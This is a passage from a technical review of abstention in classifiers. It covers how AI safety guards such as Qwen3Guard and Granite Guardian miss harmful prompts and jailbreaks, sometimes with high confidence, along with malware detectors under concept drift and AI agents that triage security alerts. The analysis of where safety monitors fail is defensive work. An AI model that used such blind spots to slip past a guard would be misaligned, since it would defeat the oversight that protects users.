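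Running the reasoning guard repeatedly would do little to reveal its mistakes. Regenerating its reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images, although its F1 score of 77 on answers implies many more mistakes than that. Na tested only one reasoning guard, so others may vary more between runs.

Na also built ResponseGuard, a guard with 2 billion parameters that computes the probability of harm in one pass, without reasoning. It was slightly more accurate than the reasoning guard on answers and about 150 times faster. Its error rate was 17.2% overall and 5.5% on the most confident half of its verdicts. The rate fell from 15.3% to 4.1% on text and from 20.1% to 8.4% on images. ResponseGuard was less accurate than the reasoning guard on prompts, mainly those with images. An operator could use the fast guard's confidence to decide which prompts to send to the reasoning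 guard.

### Predicting a guard's mistakes from outside

When a guard returns only its verdict, an operator can train a second model to judge whether the verdict is right. Faulkner and colleagues tested this on 13 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that an AI model reads) and harmless text. They held out each dataset in turn and trained the second model on the other twelve, so that they always tested it on an unfamiliar source.

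The three guards did badly on these data. Granite Guardian 3.1 was right 58% of the time, Qwen3Guard-8B 68% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 69%, and they missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful inputs. GPT-5.4, shown ten examples of right and wrong verdicts, did much better at judging whether a verdict was correct. The best version for each guard was right about 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts, 79% of Qwen3Guard's and 83% of gpt-oss-safeguard's.

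With only two labels, however, judging a verdict amounts to classifying the input. If an "unsafe" verdict is wrong, the input must be safe. A model that judges 84% of Granite's verdicts correctly could therefore replace Granite and classify 84% of the inputs correctly. The result may mean only that GPT-5.4 is a better classifier than Granite, not that it has learned when Granite fails. Faulkner and colleagues don't report how well GPT-5.4 classifies the inputs without seeing the guard's verdict, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

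GPT-5.4 gave no probabilities, so the test of abstention used five cheaper models (three fine-tuned language models and two small neural networks). Using the best of the five for each guard lowered the AURC from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. The operator could keep 37.5–52.0% of the guards' verdicts at an observed error rate of 15%, or 23.8–36.1% at 10%.

One of the small networks worked almost as well as the best language model. It used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The other used embeddings made coarser and noisier to protect privacy. At an error rate of 10%, it kept less than 2% of the verdicts of two of the guards.

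An operator could not have obtained the retained shares in advance, because Faulkner and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They pooled the held-out cases from all 13 datasets, sorted them by predicted correctness and found how many they could keep within each error limit. They then reported the best model for each guard. The pool has about 46,500 cases, so chance alone probably did little to improve the figures, but choosing the thresholds required labels from datasets that were supposed to be unfamiliar.

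An operator would have to set the threshold on familiar data and then apply it to new traffic, and the study doesn't give the resulting error rate. The operator can't infer it from the predicted probabilities, because even the best had a calibration error of about 21 points on the held-out datasets. For example, keeping only verdicts with a predicted correctness above 0.85 would not ensure an error rate below 15%.

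The 15% is also an average over the whole pool. Seven datasets with 6,000 cases each make up 90% of the pool, so the overall error rate could stay at 15% even if half of the retained verdicts on a small dataset were wrong. The lower AURC is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a single threshold, although choosing the best of five models on the test data makes it look somewhat better too. These results support using a second model to decide which verdicts to check first, but not to promise a particular error rate.

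### Confident misses

All these tests measure how abstention affects errors overall, and most errors in ordinary traffic may be false alarms. Suppose Llama Guard 3 screens 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful, with the error rates Hu measured. It would miss about 35 harmful prompts and raise about 475 false alarms. Suppose also that it had low confidence in every false alarm and high confidence in every miss. Sending the low-confidence verdicts to reviewers who make no mistakes would remove 93% of the errors, but all 35 missed prompts would still reach the chatbot.

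Hu's error rates at 80% and 50% coverage combine misses and false alarms, so they can't rule out this pattern. The calibration results suggest it is a risk for some models. OLMo's calibration error was 31 points on harmful items and 6 on harmless ones, so it was often confident when it missed something. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse, with 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. An operator should therefore measure the miss rate separately at each level of coverage.

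The lopsided abstention band from the earlier example can catch some misses. If its lower edge is 0.02, a harmful prompt goes to review when the guard gives it a 0.05 probability of harm, but still gets through at 0.001. Lek and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard gave substantially more wrong verdicts with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did, so the choice of guard affects how many mistakes a threshold can catch.

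A second model can catch a guard's confident miss only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Faulkner and colleagues found that their correctness models shared some failures, and in such cases both the guard's verdict and the check on it would be wrong.

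## Malware detectors: abstaining while software changes

A malware detector's confidence scores may separate its correct classifications from its mistakes well at deployment but poorly a year later, because the programs it classifies keep changing. This change is called concept drift, and much of it is deliberate. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) note in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that attackers modify malware to add functions and to evade detection. Harmless software also changes as developers add features.

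In *Transcending TRANSCEND* (2020), Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on apps from 2014. Drebin gives each permission, web address or other component of an app a fixed weight and adds up the weights. When tested on apps from the following years, it did worse than random guessing in less than a year.

Random train-test splits hide this decline. Suppose a malware family appears in March 2023 and spreads in hundreds of similar variants. A random split puts some variants in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector recognises the family in the test. A detector deployed in January 2023 would have had no examples of the family to train on. The split also makes the confidence scores look better, because few test apps differ much from the training apps.

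*DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for a realistic test. All training apps must be older than the test apps, the malicious and harmless test apps must come from the same period, and the share of malware must match real life, which is about 10% for Android. If the malicious test apps were from 2016 and the harmless ones from 2018, a detector could score well by telling old apps from new ones.

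### Quarantine

Malware scanners usually abstain by quarantining a file, which means holding it where nobody can run it until someone decides what to do with it. The file can go to an analyst, a sandbox or an AI agent that analyses malware. Until the decision, quarantine has the same effect as blocking, so a harmful file does no damage, but the owner of a harmless one can't use it. A review therefore delays the owner as well as taking the analyst's time.

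Analysts can examine only a small share of new apps. McFadden and colleagues cite a 2016 estimate that an average company can review 80 samples a day, and a 2019 estimate that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store. Both figures are old, but at that rate a company could review less than 1% of 10,000 daily submissions.

### Transcend and Transcendent

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, proposed comparing new programs statistically with the training programs, to reveal that a detector is going out of date before its performance drops. They tried the method on Android malware and on families of Windows malware. Barbero and colleagues later explained why it works and made it fast enough to use, under the name Transcendent. It handles each new program in four steps:

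1. The detector gives its ordinary verdict, for example "harmless".
2. A nonconformity score measures how poorly the program fits that class. For Drebin, the score is higher the closer the program lies to the boundary between the classes.
3. The program's credibility is its conformal p-value for the predicted class, here the share of calibration programs in that class that fit no better than it does. In a small worked example in the paper, the credibility is 0.714, or five in seven.
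4. If the credibility is below the threshold for that class, the system withholds the verdict.

With Drebin and a single calibration set, credibility ranks the programs in each predicted class in the same order as their distance from the boundary, but uses a separate scale for each class. A new kind of malware that falls far on the harmless side of the boundary therefore gets high credibility and is accepted as harmless.

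The thresholds come from labelled calibration programs. Barbero and colleagues tried random pairs of thresholds and, among those that withheld fewer than 15% of verdicts, kept the pair with the highest F1 on accepted programs.

Calibration was the slow part of the original method because it retrained the detector once for each training program, leaving that program out. On the newer dataset this would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time. One version of Transcendent calibrates on a single part of the training data that it sets aside, which took 11.5 hours. Another splits the data into ten parts, trains ten detectors that each leave out a different part, and accepts a verdict if more than half of the detectors accept it. This took about 36 hours.

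The main test used about 259,000 Android apps, with those from 2014 for training and those from the following 48 months for testing. Without abstention, Drebin's F1 averaged between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on the version. With abstention, its F1 on the apps it still classified averaged 0.76 with the single split and 0.95 with the ten-detector vote. Thresholds on the detector's output probabilities gave only 0.39 and 0.53.

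On withheld apps, the single-split version had an F1 of zero in every month, which means the detector would have caught none of the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have misclassified all of the withheld apps, but F1 ignores harmless apps that a detector correctly clears, so the quarantine could have held any number of those.

The systems also withheld an average of 26 apps a day, above the roughly 20 that the 15% limit corresponded to, and the rate rose from year to year. Barbero and colleagues recommend retraining when the rate rises. They also tested thresholds chosen to withhold as few apps as possible while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration apps. With these thresholds, the withheld share stayed below 10%, but F1 on accepted apps declined over time.

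These results are better evidence than the original ones from 2017, because drifting apps were easier to spot in the earlier Android test. That test simulated drift by joining two separate collections of apps, and its training and test malware differed more than three times as much, by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the newer data. How much the method helps also depends on the drift. On PDF files gathered over five weeks, which changed little, ordinary probability thresholds worked much better than they had on Android apps, though Transcendent still outperformed them.

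### Sixteen confidence scores over 30 months

Herzog and colleagues built a test framework called AURORA to check whether confidence scores stay useful under drift. The October 2026 version of their study covers ten Android detectors. Some have more than one score, and four further detector versions use Transcendent's credibility, for a total of sixteen confidence scores. The detectors trained on about 68,000 apps from 2021 and judged new apps month by month. Each month they also received the correct labels for 400 apps, chosen for low confidence, and retrained. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024.

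Herzog and colleagues simulated abstention with a target of 400 referrals to analysts a month. At the start of each month, they set the threshold at the 2,400th-highest uncertainty score of the previous six months, which would have produced an average of 400 referrals a month over that period. This method needs no labels, unlike Transcendent's own threshold search. Operators rarely have a representative set of recent labels, because analysts mostly label the apps that looked doubtful.

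The table shows half of the sixteen scores. "Errors caught" is the share of a month's errors that were among the 400 apps with the least certain predictions that month. "Class probability" is the higher of the two probabilities the detector gives to the classes.

| Detector and score | F1, all apps | Errors caught | F1, accepted apps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD, margin | 43.5% | 30.6% | 43.6% | +0.1 |
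| DeepDrebin, class probability | 38.5% | 30.3% | 31.1% | −7.4 |
| DeepDrebin, Transcendent with vote | 38.4% | 26.7% | 45.4% | +7.0 |
| Random forest, class probability | 37.8% | 29.6% | 24.7% | −13.0 |
| HCC, class probability | 39.1% | 27.4% | 25.8% | −13.3 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 17.2% | 43.2% | +4.1 |
| CADE, class probability | 38.3% | 21.4% | 2.7% | −35.5 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 18.0% | 42.5% | +4.2 |

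No score caught more than 30.6% of a month's errors, and the rest were among apps rated safer to judge. Choosing 400 apps at random would have caught 11.7% on average, so the scores were still informative. Some detectors were wrong most often where they were most confident. When CADE used distance from its training groups as its score, 16.8% of its most confident 1% of verdicts were wrong, about twice the overall error rate of a typical detector in the test.

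Abstention lowered F1 on accepted apps for nine of the sixteen scores. The four Transcendent versions gained the most, from 6.0 to 7.0 points.

Abstention did better on three older datasets, where Herzog and colleagues tested five of the methods. DeepDrebin and the Transcendent versions improved at every referral target. But there were also large losses. On AndroZoo, one of the three datasets, HCC's F1 fell from 84.5% on all apps to about 51% to 54% on accepted apps with a target of 400 referrals.

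### How withholding errors can lower F1

If a detector makes $D$ correct detections, $A$ false alarms and $M$ misses, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2D}{2D + A + M}.$$

F1 on the accepted apps rises when the detector abstains on an app it would have misclassified, and falls when it abstains on malware it would have caught. Abstaining on a harmless app it would have cleared doesn't change F1. Abstention therefore lowers F1 whenever it removes a larger share of the detector's correct malware detections than of its errors.

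Suppose a detector judges 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious. It can use either of two confidence scores to withhold 100 verdicts.

| Verdicts given | Correct detections | False alarms | Misses | Correctly cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 50 | 880 | 58.8% |
| 900, first score | 20 | 5 | 45 | 830 | 44.4% |
| 900, second score | 50 | 20 | 30 | 800 | 66.7% |

Both scores remove 20 of the 70 errors and reduce the error rate from 7.0% to 5.6%. The first score also withholds 30 of the 50 correct detections, so F1 falls by 14 points. The second withholds only verdicts of "harmless", so F1 rises by 8 points.

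Abstaining can help or hurt the same classifier, depending on the score used to decide when to abstain. HCC made the same mistakes in both of its rows, but it lost 13.3 points with the class probability and gained 4.1 with the pseudo-loss. The pseudo-loss compares an app with the labelled apps most similar to it and is high when their labels disagree with the classifier's verdict. It ranked errors worse than the class probability did, both among the 400 least certain apps and by E-AURC (7.12 against 5.36, multiplied by 100), but it evidently withheld fewer correct detections relative to the errors it removed. The comparison is imperfect because the pseudo-loss threshold also withheld more apps, 16.2% against 10.2%.

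Credibility favours correct detections because of how it is defined. Herzog and colleagues used the detector's signed score as the nonconformity measure, so malware the detector misses counts as fitting the malicious class worse than any program it flags. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 100 malicious calibration apps and raises false alarms on 10 of 1,000 harmless ones. Every new detection then has a credibility of at least 0.30, while a borderline "harmless" verdict can have one of 0.01. A single threshold for both classes will withhold the borderline "harmless" verdicts first. This probably explains much of Transcendent's gain in AURORA, since its versions ranked errors about as well as the detectors they were built on. It also means that few false alarms go to analysts.

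These changes in F1 do not include the results of analysts' reviews of the withheld apps. If analysts judge all 100 withheld apps in the example correctly, the first score leaves 45 misses and 5 false alarms, for a final F1 of 68.8%, and the second leaves 30 misses and 20 false alarms, for a final F1 of 73.7%. Both are better than the 58.8% without abstention, even though the first score reduced F1 on accepted apps to 44.4%. With the earlier illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a review, the total penalty falls from 5,200 to 4,750 with the first score and 3,400 with the second.

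Herzog and colleagues state this limit and don't estimate the outcome after review, so the nine losses don't show that nine detectors would protect users less well if they abstained. The losses do matter where no review follows, or where someone judges the detector only by its automatic verdicts.

### Workload and ranking under drift

A threshold that would have produced 400 referrals a month in the past may not do so next month, partly because the number of apps changes. Suppose an average of 4,000 apps arrived per month over the previous six months, so the threshold withholds the least certain 10%. If 3,000 apps arrive next month and their scores are distributed as before, analysts get 300 referrals. In AURORA, monthly arrivals fell from about 5,600 to 1,700 over the test.

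Herzog and colleagues compared three ways of setting the threshold. The deviation in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the monthly referrals and 400, for the median score.

| Threshold | Deviation from 400 referrals | Average F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed after June 2022 | 257 | 34.1% |
| Reset monthly from all earlier months | 205 | 33.0% |
| Reset monthly from the last six months | 148 | 31.5% |

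Resetting the threshold from recent months kept the workload closest to the target, but the deviation of 148 was still more than a third of the target. The higher F1 with a fixed threshold is mostly a side effect of making fewer referrals. DeepDrebin, for example, sent analysts 104 apps a month with a fixed threshold and 333 with monthly resets, and the extra referrals removed correct detections along with errors. HCC's pseudo-loss, by contrast, gained 14.6 points of F1 with a fixed threshold by withholding 38% of all apps, or 1,159 a month.

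Even with monthly resets, thirteen of the sixteen scores produced fewer referrals on average than the target, and for twelve of them the gap widened over time. With CADE's class probability, the detector withheld 23.6% of apps, about twice the target. An operator who hires just enough analysts for 400 cases a month could therefore have far too few cases or far too many, depending on the score.

The uncertainty scores also became worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones. Herzog and colleagues measured the probability that a wrong verdict has a higher uncertainty than a right one from the same month, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Between the first and last six months, this probability fell from 0.72 to 0.65 for DeepDrebin and from 0.62 to 0.48 for HCC's pseudo-loss. Thirteen of the sixteen scores trended downward. Transcendent did not prevent the decline. For its voting version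 of DeepDrebin, the probability fell from 0.71 to 0.61, a steeper decline than DeepDrebin's own.

F1 on all apps also fell, by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month, despite monthly retraining. This decline was specific to the newest dataset, and F1 was stable or rising in most tests on two of the older ones. But a good F1 doesn't guarantee a good ranking. On AndroZoo, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking measure fell from 0.76 to 0.46. Resetting the threshold can't reveal this problem, because it uses only the scores. The number of referrals could stay on target while they contain fewer and fewer of the detector's mistakes. An operator has to label some of the accepted apps too to see whether this is happening.

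### Learning when to abstain

McFadden and colleagues trained their detector, DRMD, to abstain using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each app, DRMD can call it harmless, call it malware or abstain by rejecting it. A correct verdict earns a reward of $r$, and a wrong one loses $r$. The reward $r$ is ten times as large for malware as for harmless apps, and it increases for more recent apps.

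The reward for abstaining depends on the verdict the detector would otherwise have given. If $c$ is a fixed cost for abstaining, the reward is

$$-10r - c \ \text{ if that verdict was right}, \qquad 0.1r - c \ \text{ if it was wrong}.$$

This is meant to discourage the detector from withholding good verdicts. But as printed, the formula never makes abstention the best action when $c$ is zero or positive. If the withheld verdict was right, abstaining loses at least $10r$, while giving the opposite verdict loses only $r$. If it was wrong, abstaining earns at most $0.1r$, while the opposite verdict earns $r$. Yet the trained detector withheld between 80 and 655 apps a month on average when $c$ was zero. Either training did not find the best policy or the code differs from the formula, so the cost $c$ doesn't have the clear meaning that the cost of a review has in Chow's rule.

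McFadden and colleagues tested abstention penalties of 0, 0.1 and 1 on two datasets, Hypercube and Transcendent's own, each with two ways of describing an app. DRMD beat the best of three conventional detectors in 11 of 12 settings, by 18.7 points of F1 on average, when all abstained on the same number of apps. But DRMD was often the better classifier even without abstention, so a fairer test of its learned abstention is to compare it with a threshold on a version of DRMD trained only to classify. The table shows this comparison at a penalty of 0.1, using the threshold result with the closest number of abstentions. Scores are F1 averaged over the test months, with the number of abstentions per month in brackets.

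| Dataset and app description | No abstention | Threshold | Learned abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, Drebin | 60.8% | 62.9% (50) | 67.4% (53) |
| Hypercube, Ramda | 44.4% | 51.5% (400) | 53.8% (630) |
| Transcendent, Drebin | 58.0% | 61.3% (200) | 61.1% (242) |
| Transcendent, Ramda | 49.7% | 55.0% (400) | 55.4% (592) |

Only the first row shows a clear advantage for learned abstention. It withheld far more apps for a small gain in the second and fourth rows, and did no better than the threshold in the third. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even the advantage in the first row could be partly luck. With a cost of 1 on the same data, the learned action scored 62.1% while withholding 45 apps a month, slightly worse than the threshold, which withheld 50.

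Adjusting the cost also gave little control over workload. On Hypercube with the Ramda description, raising it from 0 to 1 reduced withheld apps only from 655 to 556 a month. A company with a fixed team of analysts would find a threshold easier to adjust.

When the withheld apps were the only new training data, a detector that rarely abstained received too few labels to keep up with drift. On the Transcendent data with the Drebin description and a cost of 1, the detector withheld about three apps a month and averaged 53.7%, below the 58.0% it reached with no abstention or retraining. Topping up the labels to 400 a month raised the average to 71.6%, which suggests that an overconfident detector's abstentions shouldn't be the only source of new labels.

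In AURORA's later test, Herzog and colleagues disabled DRMD's reject action and used a threshold on its margin instead, so the results don't settle whether learned abstention works. In that form, DRMD had the highest F1 of all the detectors, 43.5%, and caught the largest share of errors among its 400 least certain apps. But withholding verdicts barely changed its F1, and 13.0% of its most confident 1% of verdicts were wrong. The two studies' F1 scores aren't directly comparable, because AURORA's test ran a year longer and counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it, while McFadden and colleagues required four.

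## "Undetermined" as a verdict in its own right

A confidence threshold withholds a weak verdict without giving a reason. An explicit "undetermined" verdict depends instead on whether the classifier has enough evidence to judge the case at all. If it doesn't, the verdict can also include what is missing, such as results from a sandbox run that never finished.

Recording which evidence is missing matters most when that evidence is easy to get. Suppose a scanner times out on a file, and 1% of all files are malicious. With no other evidence, this file also has a 1% chance of being malicious. Under the earlier illustrative penalties of 100 for a miss and 2 for a review by an analyst, a classifier should clear any file with less than a 2% chance of being malicious, so it clears this one even though nobody has examined it. If a second scan carries a penalty of only 0.1 and would settle the matter,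 it is worthwhile for any file with more than a 0.1% chance of being malicious. The operator can order that scan only if the system has recorded the timeout.

### Checking whether the evidence suffices

Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested AI systems on claims for unemployment benefits in Colorado. Some claims were clearly eligible, some were clearly ineligible, and others lacked a fact needed to decide. Four leading AI platforms could consult the statutes and the state's official guidance, but they were right on only 15% of the incomplete cases on average, because they usually decided anyway. More elaborate prompts, including explicit instructions to withhold a decision when facts were missing, made the systems withhold decisions on clear cases too.

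A checklist worked better. The system first uses the guidance to list what a decision requires, then checks each requirement against the facts. It decides only if there are no gaps. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive" and lists them. This method was right on 89% of all cases. The printed definition of a gap covers any requirement that the facts don't satisfy, which would include one the claimant is known to have failed. A working checklist needs to mark each item as met, not met or not known.

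*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) describes a simpler approach, a prompt that has a language model judge whether it has enough information before it answers. The model's options are to answer now or seek more information, and the probability it gives to answering now serves as a measure of sufficiency. This separates the question of whether the information is sufficient from the question of what the answer is, but the operator still has to set a threshold, and the probability doesn't identify the missing evidence.

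Training can also teach a model to recognize missing evidence but not insufficient evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied fact-checking models that label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One model had learned the last label from examples with an empty marker in place of evidence. It recognized these markers perfectly but failed on all 54 test cases in which the evidence was on topic but didn't settle the claim, giving the correct label an average probability of 1.3%. A model trained on passages that nearly matched the claim labeled 69% of these cases correctly. A malware detector that has learned "unknown" only from unreadable files could similarly fail on a packed program with a few readable strings.

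### No sign of harm, or no real check

An empty search result can mean that nothing harmful happened or that the search looked in the wrong place. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured what happens when an AI system confuses the two. They gave GPT-4.1 a set of 1,247 security alerts from a recorded company network, 225 of them caused by an attack. The model could search the network's logs before dismissing an alert or escalating it to an analyst. The researchers tried five ways of organizing this work, and each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

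The model missed attacks far more often when its searches returned nothing. With ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each search after seeing the previous result, it dismissed 30.3% of attack alerts when at least one search had returned records and 98.6% when none had.

In the published totals for the five methods, 1,148 investigations found no records and ended in a dismissal, and 211 of those alerts (18%) came from the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole sample, so finding no records hardly changed the odds that an alert came from the attack. When at least one search had returned records, only about 9% of dismissals were wrong.

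Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that logs whether each search found records, ran but found nothing, or failed. AIDA treats an empty result as an open question unless the result establishes a harmless explanation. It may dismiss an alert only if it has positive evidence of harmless activity or its investigation is complete enough to justify closing the case. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the other methods.

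AIDA has no final "undetermined" verdict. One of its agents can request another round of searches and specify the missing evidence, but the last round must end in a decision. With GPT-4.1, no investigation went beyond the first round, so these requests can't explain AIDA's improvement over the best earlier method, which had an F1 of 0.744 on the full set of alerts. On a subset of 300 alerts, AIDA had an F1 of 0.952, compared with 0.917 without its two reviewing agents, so most of the improvement probably came from the way AIDA gathers and records evidence.

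The log doesn't show whether a search was good. In a test on a different attack, AIDA searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a scan of many addresses. It found nothing except the original alert, and all its agents agreed to dismiss a real attack.

### When MARS returns "unknown"

Choi gave six language models the same evidence about 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. The MARS experiments compared three ways of labelling a program benign, suspicious, malicious or unknown:

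- **Direct classification:** The language model chooses the label, and its instructions permit "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient.
- **Claim scoring:** The model lists claims about the program, such as "contains commands for starting at login", and a fixed formula adds up points for them. A program is "unknown" only if the list is empty.
- **Rules only:** Fixed rules score the program without a language model. A Linux program is suspicious from 3.0 points and malicious from 7.0, and anything lower is benign or unknown.

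Claim scoring makes "unknown" rare by design. For the model GLM-5.2, the formula labels a program benign if it scores below 3.025. A single claim of the least important type and lowest severity scores 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.275, so one trivial observation is enough to change the label from "unknown" to "benign".

The table, calculated from Choi's counts, shows how many harmless programs received neither a benign label nor an alert. The language model figures combine all six models and may include failed outputs as well as "unknown" labels.

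| Method | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 128 of 297 | 211 of 300 |
| Direct classification | 6 of 1,782 | 0 of 1,800 |
| Claim scoring | 2 of 1,782 | 0 of 1,800 |

The language models rarely used the label, even when it would have prevented mistakes. In direct classification, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised alerts on 55 of the 297 harmless Windows programs and called none of them unknown. The rules-only detector used the label constantly. This was justified for Linux programs, since the detector had no rules written for them and raised no alerts on the 298 malicious ones.

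Because "unknown" counted as an error, labeling a malicious program "unknown" scored no better than labeling it "benign". Under this scoring, direct classification was more accurate than claim scoring for all six models, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points on programs where both methods returned usable output. Direct classification was still more accurate when Choi chose the formula's threshold using the correct labels of the test programs, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the difference.

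Missing evidence also reduced detection more with claim scoring than with direct classification. When Choi deleted the details that the fixed rules look for, the share of malicious programs that raised an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with claim scoring and 10.0 percentage points with direct classification. Deleting evidence should move a program towards "unknown", but in the formula, fewer claims usually mean a lower score, and a low score means "benign".

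Claim scoring lets an operator change the rule later. Choi recalculated all 9,456 archived labels exactly without calling a language model, and a different scoring policy changed about half of them. An operator could apply another rule to the same records, such as requiring at least three claims before the system may call a program benign.

It also helps to record whether an "unknown" came from the model's judgement, as in direct classification, or from a rule, as in claim scoring. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between verdicts of insufficient evidence that come from the model judging the claim and those that come from a validation rule overriding the model. Better instructions might correct an overcautious model, but they won't change a rule.

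Obtaining the missing evidence doesn't always help. Choi's system can run a program for 60 seconds and record what it does, and it marks this evidence as unavailable if the run fails. In a small test with claim scoring, adding these recordings raised alerts on malicious Windows programs from five of seven to all seven, but lowered them on Linux from six of seven to five.

### "Uncertain" or "requires further investigation"

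An undetermined verdict can end a case or prompt another search. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) uses a separate label for each. One language model call plans searches of the logs, another summarizes the results, and a third returns one of four verdicts. "Malicious" and "benign" require sufficient evidence. "Uncertain" means the evidence is inconclusive and contains no clue worth following. "Requires further investigation" means more data could settle the case, so it goes back for another round. The system allows two rounds in total.

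The researchers tested four models on two half-hour windows of logs from a web server, one during an attack and one without. Each model investigated each window 100 times, starting from an alert whose only text was "Suspicious behaviour".

| Model | Attack: malicious | Attack: uncertain | Attack: second round | No attack: benign | No attack: uncertain | No attack: second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
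| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 6% | 15% | 89% | 10% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 15% | 37% | 52% | 48% | 35% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 2% | 0% | 85% | 14% | 0% |

Only nine of the 800 runs ended in a wrong verdict. Seven missed the attack and two raised a false alarm. But the models used the labels very differently despite having the same instructions. In the runs without an attack, Claude asked for a second round in 75 and remained uncertain in only 10, so at least 65 of those second rounds ended in a verdict. GPT-5-mini asked for a second round in 98 and never reached a verdict. These logs evidently couldn't meet its standard for "benign." In practice, it would send every harmless alert like this one to an analyst and save no work on them.

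The study also ran the models without the searches, with only the alert and a summary of the logs. Eilertsen and colleagues' figures show that 264 of the 400 runs ended in "uncertain" and 136 in "benign", although they state that all the models wrongly called the attack benign. GPT-5-mini was uncertain every time, which was reasonable with so little evidence, whereas Gemma called the attack benign every time. Both models get the reported 0% accuracy on the attack if "uncertain" counts as wrong.

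These percentages measure how consistently each model handled two particular windows of logs, not how often it would be right on other alerts. Running a model a hundred times on the same logs gives much weaker evidence of that than running it once on each of a hundred different alerts.

### Project Ire

Some systems check each claim in a report but have no undetermined verdict for the whole case. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* introduced an AI agent that takes programs apart to find out what they do. The agent examines a program function by function, records its findings in a "chain of evidence", and labels the program malicious or benign. A validator then compares the claims in the agent's report with that evidence and with statements from human experts.

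In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent correctly identified a program that shuts down antivirus software. It also mistook one function for a defence against debugging (examining a program as it runs). The validator flagged this claim as unsupported, and the final report stated that the agent could not fully confirm it. The verdict was still "malicious", because the attack on antivirus software was enough by itself.

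Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, from June 2026, describes the same restraint in the analysis of a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. On May 28, only one of 72 antivirus engines on VirusTotal had flagged the program. Ire called it malicious after analysing its code. One function had a name that suggested intercepting network traffic, but its code only made the program start at login. Ire reported the name as suspicious and did not claim that the program intercepted traffic. The file also contained the text "BelievemeIamMustang-Panda", a reference to a known hacking group, but Ire did not attribute the program to that group. Microsoft chose this example, so it does not show how often Ire is this restrained.

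Some claims can stay open when the verdict is malicious, because one proven attack is enough. A benign verdict is harder to support, since any unexplained part of the program could be the harmful one. *Project Ire*, Microsoft's current page for the project, still describes a choice between malicious and benign.

Microsoft tested Ire on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts. Of the files Ire flagged, 89% were malware (its precision), but it caught 26% of the malware in the set (its recall). It also flagged 4% of the harmless files.

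These three figures are enough to calculate how much malware remained among the files Ire did not flag. If $h$ is the share of malware in the whole set, then

$$\frac{0.26h}{0.26h + 0.04(1-h)} = 0.89,$$

which gives $h \approx 0.555$. For 4,000 files, the numbers would be roughly as follows.

| | Malware | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 580 | 70 | 650 |
| Not flagged | 1,640 | 1,710 | 3,350 |
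| Total | 2,220 | 1,780 | 4,000 |

By this calculation, about 49% of the unflagged files were malware, though the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 54% because Microsoft rounded its figures. About 55% of all files in the set were malware, so an analyst could learn very little from Ire's "benign" label.

Calling all 3,350 of these files "undetermined" would describe them better and keep anyone from treating them as safe. Under the earlier scoring, the expected penalty for a file with a 49% chance of being malware is 49 if it is cleared, about 5 if it is blocked, and 2 if it gets a perfect review. The label would not reduce the analysts' work, because they would still have to examine 84% of the files.

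An undetermined verdict would save work if Ire reserved "benign" for programs in which it could explain every important function. Suppose 1,000 of the unflagged files met that standard and only 10 were malware. The operator could clear those 1,000, and analysts would receive the other 2,350, about 69% of which would be malware. The published precision and recall don't show whether Ire could separate the files this well.

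### Missing evidence and unclear policy

More evidence can't settle every undetermined case. Sometimes two people who know all the facts still disagree because they apply different rules. Afane and colleagues make the same distinction in law, between lacking the facts needed to apply a rule and not knowing what the rule means. When the rule is unclear, someone with authority has to clarify it, because an investigation can only supply facts.

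Malware analysis also raises policy questions. According to Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Microsoft's criteria include a category for potentially unwanted applications. An analyst may know exactly what such a program does, such as filling the screen with advertisements, and still need a policy to decide whether to block it. Labelling the program "unknown" would send it back for analysis that is already complete.

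Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label mainly covers content that policies treat differently, but the definition in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also includes content whose harmfulness depends on context, which may be missing. A children's service might block a violent scene from a novel that a writing tool would allow, even when the scene is clearly fiction. The earlier sentence telling someone to go back to a certain region is different, because only the surrounding conversation would show whether it was abuse.

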